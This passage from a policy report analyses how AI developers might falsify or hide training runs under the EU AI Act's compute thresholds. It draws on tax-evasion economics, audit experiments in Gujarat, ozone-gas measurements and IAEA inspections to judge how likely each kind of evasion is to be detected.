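Regulators were not the first to find any of these cases, or the turbines in Memphis, which residents and a law centre exposed. In most of the cases, outsiders could inspect something, such as a published document, a downloadable model or a public website. The exception is the Medicare portal, where OpenAI told the agency. Outsiders would have nothing to inspect if a firm put a false number in a private file or did a training run on its own chips.

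OpenAI appears in four of the seven rows, which may reflect scrutiny as much as conduct. OpenAI counted its 80 incidents itself, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses, and nobody has independently confirmed them. A company that monitored its agents less closely would have fewer incidents to report.

#### Why the list can't give a ratio

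A successful concealment never becomes a case. The number of cases that anyone can count is therefore:

known cases = number of evasions × chance of discovery

Known cases don't show whether AI companies misreport training runs more often than they hide them, because nobody knows how likely either is to be discovered. Suppose ten firms under-report a run and ten others hide one. If auditors discover 30% of the false figures and 3% of the hidden runs, they should expect to find three false figures and, most likely, no hidden run. Misreporting would then look far more common than hiding, although the two were equally frequent. If 100 firms had hidden a run instead of ten, auditors would expect to find three of each, and the two would look equally common although hiding was ten times as frequent.

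An empty list is almost as uninformative. If ten firms had cheated and each had a 5% chance of being caught so far, there would be a 60% chance that none had been caught. The actual chance of being caught may be lower than 5%, given how recently enforcement began.

Auditing randomly chosen models would give an estimate of how often firms declare false figures. It wouldn't work for hidden runs, because auditors can't sample models that nobody has declared.

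## How firms cheat under other reporting rules

Tax offices, pollution boards and arms inspectors have dealt with false and missing declarations for decades, and some have measured how common each kind is. Their records show when people tend to file a false declaration and when they tend to file none, but they can't be used to estimate rates for AI developers, who are few, rich and newly regulated. Economists built a simple model of this choice for income tax.

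### When cheating pays

Allingham and Sandmo (1972), in *Income tax evasion*, treated a false tax return as a gamble. The tax office doesn't know the taxpayer's true income and checks only some returns. If it skips this one, the taxpayer keeps the unpaid tax. If it checks, the taxpayer pays a penalty. Someone who cared only about the average result would follow this rule:

cheat if gain > chance of detection × penalty

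*An Evasive Topic*, a review of the theory, explains that the taxpayer in the original model also dislikes risk, and so will cheat only if the odds are better than these.

The EU AI Act has the same maximum fine for failing to notify and for giving false answers, so the two routes differ mainly in how likely the AI Office is to catch the firm. Take a large developer with a turnover of EUR 20 billion, whose fine can reach EUR 600 million, and Corvane with a turnover of EUR 200 million, whose fine can reach EUR 15 million. Nobody has measured the chance of detection for either kind of evasion. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the Office catches 30% of false figures and 3% of hidden runs:

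| What the firm does | Chance of detection (illustrative) | Expected fine, large developer | Expected fine, Corvane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a false figure | 30% | EUR 180 million | EUR 4.5 million |
| Hides the run | 3% | EUR 18 million | EUR 0.45 million |

Suppose also that the extra duties for a systemic-risk model would cost the large developer EUR 30 million over the model's life and would cost Corvane EUR 3 million. On these numbers, both firms would lose by falsifying the figure and gain by hiding the run.

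The rule leaves out the cost of hiding. If Corvane had to build its own secret site, even the cheapest kind would cost about $40 million, more than ten times what Corvane saved. If it used chips it already rented, hiding the run would cost almost nothing extra. A firm that hides a run by keeping the model in-house also gives up sales, which could be worth far more than EUR 30 million to a large developer.

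A firm that is caught also loses what it saved, because the duties apply from the day the model crossed the threshold. With a 30% chance of detection, the large developer would then need to save EUR 257 million, rather than 180 million, for a false figure to be profitable. The Commission can also order a firm to withdraw a model, which could hurt the firm more than the fine.

The fine is EUR 600 million for the large developer, or 3% of its annual turnover, and EUR 15 million for Corvane, or 7.5% of its turnover. A small firm that dislikes risk may therefore comply even when cheating is the better choice under the rule.

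A taxpayer who hides more income saves more tax, but a developer that underreports its training compute gets the whole benefit as soon as its figure drops below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Understating the figure further only makes detection more likely, so a firm that gives a false figure has a strong incentive to choose one just below the threshold.

In the EU, the 30% in the table can apply only after the Office has asked for the firm's documentation, because the Office has no figure to check until then.

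### A secret shared by many people

The model predicts far more cheating than occurs in real tax systems. Audits are rare in rich countries and fines are modest, yet most people pay most of their tax. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, *Economica*, 2016) attributes this to the number of people who know the true figures.

A large company needs accurate records to run its business, and many of its employees use them. If the company and its staff agree to declare lower wages than it pays, any one of them can expose the agreement. Someone may fall out with a manager, a new recruit may have scruples, or a clerk may hand an inspector the real accounts by mistake. If each of N informed people has a probability ε of giving the secret away, then:

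chance that someone does = 1 − (1 − ε)^N

If each informed employee independently has a 1% chance (ε) of exposing the evasion, the chance of discovery is 10% with ten informed employees, 39% with fifty and 95% with three hundred. Kleven and colleagues calculate that, at the same ε and with a fine of 20% of the evaded tax, cheating stops being profitable at 179 informed employees. A small fine is enough at that size because discovery is very likely.

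We can apply the same arithmetic to training runs, though the 1% is invented. A run on the scale of Llama 3 might involve several hundred people, and Corvane's a few dozen. A false figure in a compliance file may involve only the people who write and approve it.

| Evasion | People who could give it away | Chance that someone does | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer, false figure | 10 | 10% | EUR 57 million |
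| Large developer, hidden run | 300 | 95% | EUR 571 million |
| Corvane, false figure | 5 | 5% | EUR 0.7 million |
| Corvane, hidden run | 30 | 26% | EUR 3.9 million |

Including insiders reverses the earlier result for the large developer, making hiding the riskier choice. If auditors and insiders work independently, with the chances in the two tables, the developer has a 37% chance of being discovered if it reports a false figure and a 95% chance if it hides the run. For Corvane the chances are 33% and 28%, a difference too small to mean anything when the inputs are invented. The results are also sensitive to the assumption that each person has a 1% chance of talking. If that chance were only 0.1%, three hundred people would expose the run 26% of the time.

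#### Who can recognise the lie

These head counts assume that everyone who knows about a run could expose it. An engineer can accidentally expose a hidden run by mentioning a 7,000-chip training job to an official who has no such run on file. A false figure is less likely to come out this way, because the engineer knows the true token count, the lawyer knows the declared total, and only someone who sees both can tell that they don't match.

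In a second version of their model, Kleven and colleagues assume that employees know only whether the firm has misreported their own pay. The firm then does best by misreporting the pay of a few of its highest-paid employees and reporting the rest honestly. As the firm grows, the pay of those few becomes a smaller share of the wage bill, so the tax office still collects nearly all the tax it is owed. They add that real corporate tax evasion often works this way, through illegal shelters that only a few accountants understand.

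That reassurance doesn't apply to training compute. Ten accountants can safely falsify only a few of the thousands of numbers in a payroll, but the same ten people could conceal the whole excess in training compute, because it is a single number. Tax shelters are a closer comparison for AI.

If a regulator published each model's declared compute, every engineer who knew the true total could spot a false one. The Commission's public list of systemic-risk models can expose a missing model but not a false total.

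#### Paying people to tell

Some governments pay people to report cheating rather than relying on accidents or conscience. Kleven and colleagues report that the American tax authority pays whistleblowers 15% to 30% of the money it recovers in large cases. They show that if the reward is a share δ of the recovered sum, a firm can't keep more than 1/δ people quiet, because each person has to gain at least as much from the evasion as the reward would pay, and all of those gains come from the same sum. The limit is six people at 15% and three at 30%.

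The EU's whistleblower directive does not entitle whistleblowers to a share of a fine. A 15% reward on a EUR 600 million fine would be EUR 90 million, more than most engineers' shares in the company are worth. On a EUR 15 million fine it would be at most EUR 2.25 million, which may not compensate someone for losing a career in a small industry. The model also ignores such losses, though Kleven and colleagues acknowledge that a firm could dismiss a whistleblower and that accounting for the lost future pay would make enforcement harder.

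### What tax records show

The United States has the fullest published estimate of how people fail to pay. The IRS, the federal tax agency, projects a gross tax gap of $696 billion for 2022, meaning the difference between the tax that people owed and what they paid on time. CPA Practice Advisor's *Tax Gap For 2022 Estimated At $696 Billion, IRS Says* gives the full breakdown:

| Reason for the gap | Amount | Share |
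|---|---|---|
| Return filed on time but understated | $539 billion | 77% |
| Tax reported but not paid on time | $94 billion | 14% |
| No return filed on time | $63 billion | 9% |

Understatement accounts for more than eight times as much unpaid tax as not filing. This doesn't show that AI firms will also mostly under-report, because the categories don't match. A taxpayer files one return for everything, so a person who declares a salary and leaves out a secret foreign account counts as under-reporting. A developer notifies the Commission of each model separately, so if it declares one model and conceals another, the second is a hidden run. An unknown part of the $539 billion in understated tax is therefore closer to hiding a run than to giving a false figure for one.

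The amounts also don't show how many people cheated and how many made mistakes, and the estimate is least reliable for the income that is best hidden. In a release a year earlier, the IRS (2023) warned that its projections can't fully account for every type of non-compliance and rest largely on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. According to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Primer*, Charles Rettig, then head of the agency, suggested in 2021 that the true gap could reach $1 trillion a year if it included cryptocurrency trading, foreign income and business income that owners wrongly pass off as their own.

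#### Income that someone else reports

The better guide to cheating is whether anyone besides the taxpayer reports the income. American employers send wage records to the government, but usually nobody else reports a plumber's cash income. Kleven and colleagues cite a 2012 IRS study in which people evaded tax on 56% of income with little or no outside reporting, and on less than 5% of income with substantial outside reporting.

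*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) tested this more directly in an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit.

Danish taxpayers evaded close to nothing on income that employers and banks had reported, but a substantial amount on income that only they reported. Audits and warning letters led them to declare more of their self-reported income, but had no effect on the rest, where there was almost nothing to correct. They reported their wages accurately because the tax office would have noticed a lie, not because they were much more honest about wages than about side jobs.

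A declared compute figure is like self-reported income, because no outside party sends the AI Office a matching number. Cloud companies could report their customers' chip-hours, as employers report wages, which would make it much harder for firms that rent chips to lie. But the check would be looser than for wages, because chip-hours give only an upper bound on training compute, and a developer that owns its chips would still have no outside party reporting on it.

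#### Moving the lie to another line

Ecuador's tax authority could check only part of a firm's return. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied almost 8,000 notices that the authority emailed to firms in 2011 and 2012. Each firm had reported less revenue than its customers, banks and export records showed, and the notice asked it to file a corrected return.

Most firms ignored the request, and only 11% to 19% of those notified in each round filed a correction. Ecuadorian law allowed prosecution for failing to reply only if an official had delivered the notice by hand, and the authority had chosen email to save money.

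The firms that raised their reported revenue apparently admitted what they thought the authority could prove. When the notice gave the authority's own figure, they raised reported revenue by 93 cents for every dollar of the gap, and over a third of the firms that filed corrections matched the figure exactly. When the notice didn't give the figure, they raised reported revenue by only 36 cents per dollar.

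For each extra dollar of revenue they reported, firms claimed another 96 cents of costs, so their taxable profit hardly rose. They most often added to "Other Administrative Costs", which the tax authority couldn't check without a full audit.

An Article 91 request could produce the same result. If the AI Office told Corvane how many chip-hours its cloud company had recorded, Corvane could accept the number and attribute the extra hours to work that doesn't count. The Office would learn more by asking Corvane for its hours first and then comparing them with the invoices.

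Carrillo and colleagues found that 26% of filings reported lower costs than the firm's suppliers and import records showed, although costs reduce the tax bill. Many of those firms owed no tax anyway, but 5% of filings by firms that did owe tax also understated costs. Officials decided whom to audit partly by a firm's profit rate, so a firm that understated its revenue had a reason to understate its costs as well and look like a smaller business with normal margins. A developer that understated both its tokens and its chip-hours would look normal on the concordance check in the same way.

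The AI Office has an easier task because it has far fewer firms to check. Ecuador had about 88,500 active companies and couldn't afford to visit them. The Commission has sent information requests to a few dozen model providers, few enough for officials to question every firm that fails to reply.

### Auditors who depend on the firm

Regulators often leave the checking to private auditors, whom the regulated firm chooses and pays. The Indian state of Gujarat has done this for polluting factories since 1996. On paper, the regulator could revoke a dishonest auditor's licence, and no audit firm could inspect the same plant for more than three years in a row.

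A factory could buy an audit report for $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the samples. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit when the true share was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, and a developer misreporting its compute would also want its figure to fall there.

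For the full experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants. They randomly placed about half of the plants under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, which covered the cost of a proper audit. Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees on average.
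- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. Such reports were 80% less likely under the new rules. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. Average pollution from the plants also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

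The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If the only change were a higher fee, the auditor could still take a bribe on top of it, and an auditor facing only random re-checks would still depend on the factory for next year's work.

If AI developers choose and pay the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028, those auditors will face the same incentives that undermined audits in Gujarat. Changing those incentives would cost little compared with a large training run. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because few organisations can audit a frontier developer and some of them also advise or work for its rivals. Developers would also worry about auditors passing their secrets to other labs.

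The re-checks would work less well for AI training runs. A factory is still emitting smoke ten days after the audit, so a second team can take its own sample. A training run is over by the time most audits begin, so a second auditor would read the same logs as the first. If the firm had falsified them, both auditors would get the same wrong number.

The new rules had no clear effect on whether plants reported at all. About 30% of plants submitted no audit report in either year of the experiment, and the difference between the two groups was small enough to be chance. Some of those plants had closed or claimed to be exempt, while others took the risk, even though the penalty could include losing their water and electricity. The experiment covered only plants on the regulator's list, so it offers no evidence about unregistered factories.

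### Two gaps in the atmosphere

Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, governments report how much of each controlled gas they produce. Scientists also measure those gases in the air, which gives them a total that no government or factory can alter. Twice in recent years, that total did not match the reports.

The first disagreement was about CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. The treaty required all countries to stop producing it by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions had risen after 2012 by more than old foam could release. The second was about HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. China and India make most of the world's HCFC-22 and had programmes to destroy the HFC-23. In 2020 Kieran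 Stanley and colleagues compared the results expected from these programmes with measurements of the air.

| | CFC-11 | HFC-23 |
|---|---|---|
| What the declarations implied | Almost no production since 2006 | Global emissions down 87% between 2014 and 2017 |
| What the air showed | Emissions up by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, after 2012 | Record emissions of about 15,900 tonnes in 2018 |
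| Probable explanation | Undeclared production | Less destruction than declared, undeclared HCFC-22 production, or both |

The illegal use of CFC-11 is the clearer case of hiding. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the global rise in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Chinese foam makers had already told the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used the gas. China tightened enforcement, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

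China's reports to the treaty body may well have been honest, because the factories were hiding production from Beijing too. The production hidden from the Chinese government led to a false total in its reports to everyone else. Similarly, a cloud company could give the AI Office what it believed was a complete list of its training customers, but the list would be incomplete if one customer had disguised its work.

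The HFC-23 measurements couldn't distinguish false declarations from hidden production, since both put the same gas into the air. The gap wasn't necessarily a breach of the treaty, because the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which added HFC-23 to the Montreal Protocol, required countries to destroy it only from 2020.

CFC-11 emissions leave a trace in the atmosphere, but nothing comparable records every AI training run. The nearest substitute would be to compare all the computing the world's chips could do with all the uses their owners declared. That comparison would be far too coarse to detect a single run. If the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted each matched an H100 at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 2.5 × 10^29 operations a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP is 0.004% of that, and a frontier run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is 0.2%. The CFC-11 anomaly was 25% of emissions,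 and scientists still took about six years to report it.

Identifying the factories, and not just the country, required talking to the people who bought the gas. They talked freely because using it was routine in their trade. Engineers at AI companies have more to lose by talking, so a stranger who called them would probably learn much less.

### Nuclear inspectors after Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Before 1991, its inspectors in Iraq worked mainly from the government's own declaration. They visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, counted the declared reactor fuel and found none missing.

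The inspectors' count was right, but Iraq had a large secret weapons programme. After the Gulf War, the United Nations gave inspectors much wider access, and they found undeclared uranium enrichment work, including electromagnetic separators at the Tarmiya site. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the earlier inspections didn't cover. Information from an Iraqi defector and foreign intelligence services helped the inspectors find the equipment.

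After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also began a rushed project to extract weapons-grade uranium from its declared fuel, which was under IAEA inspection. It hoped to finish between inspectors' visits, but the war stopped the project. A government could therefore have an accurate declaration on file while running a secret programme nearby and planning to violate the declaration.

The agency's inspectors began to judge whether a declaration was complete as well as correct. The Additional Protocol of 1997 requires countries that accept it to declare much more, including uranium mines, certain research and the manufacture of key equipment. Inspectors can also visit other locations at 24 hours' notice and wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles.

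Particles can also expose a false declaration. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Samples from the plant showed that it had done so several times. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The main lesson for AI is that checking a declared model, even perfectly, provides no evidence about undeclared ones. The AI Office could confirm every number in Corvane's documentation and still miss a second run on the same cluster, as inspectors at Tuwaitha missed undeclared work in the buildings next door. Declarations of clusters and chip purchases would help the office check whether developers had declared every run, much as the Additional Protocol helped the IAEA check whether states' declarations were complete.

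The technical tools of nuclear inspection don't transfer as easily to AI. An enrichment plant has few purposes and leaves particles that last for years. A computing cluster has thousands of legal uses, and the lasting trace of a training run is the trained model, which fits on a few disks. The AI Office also lacks the nuclear inspectors' right of entry, though it has the advantage that a company in the EU can't leave the AI Act in protest, as a state can leave a treaty.

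Iraq also shows the risk of relying on insiders to reveal a secret. Thousands of people worked on its programme, yet it stayed secret for years. Kleven and colleagues allow for this, noting that organised crime can keep its members quiet by threatening severe retaliation, which ordinary firms can't do. A dictatorship can make the same threats. A developer in Paris or San Francisco can dismiss or sue an employee who leaks, but one that works for a government that imprisons leakers could keep a run secret among far more people than the 1% in the earlier example would allow.
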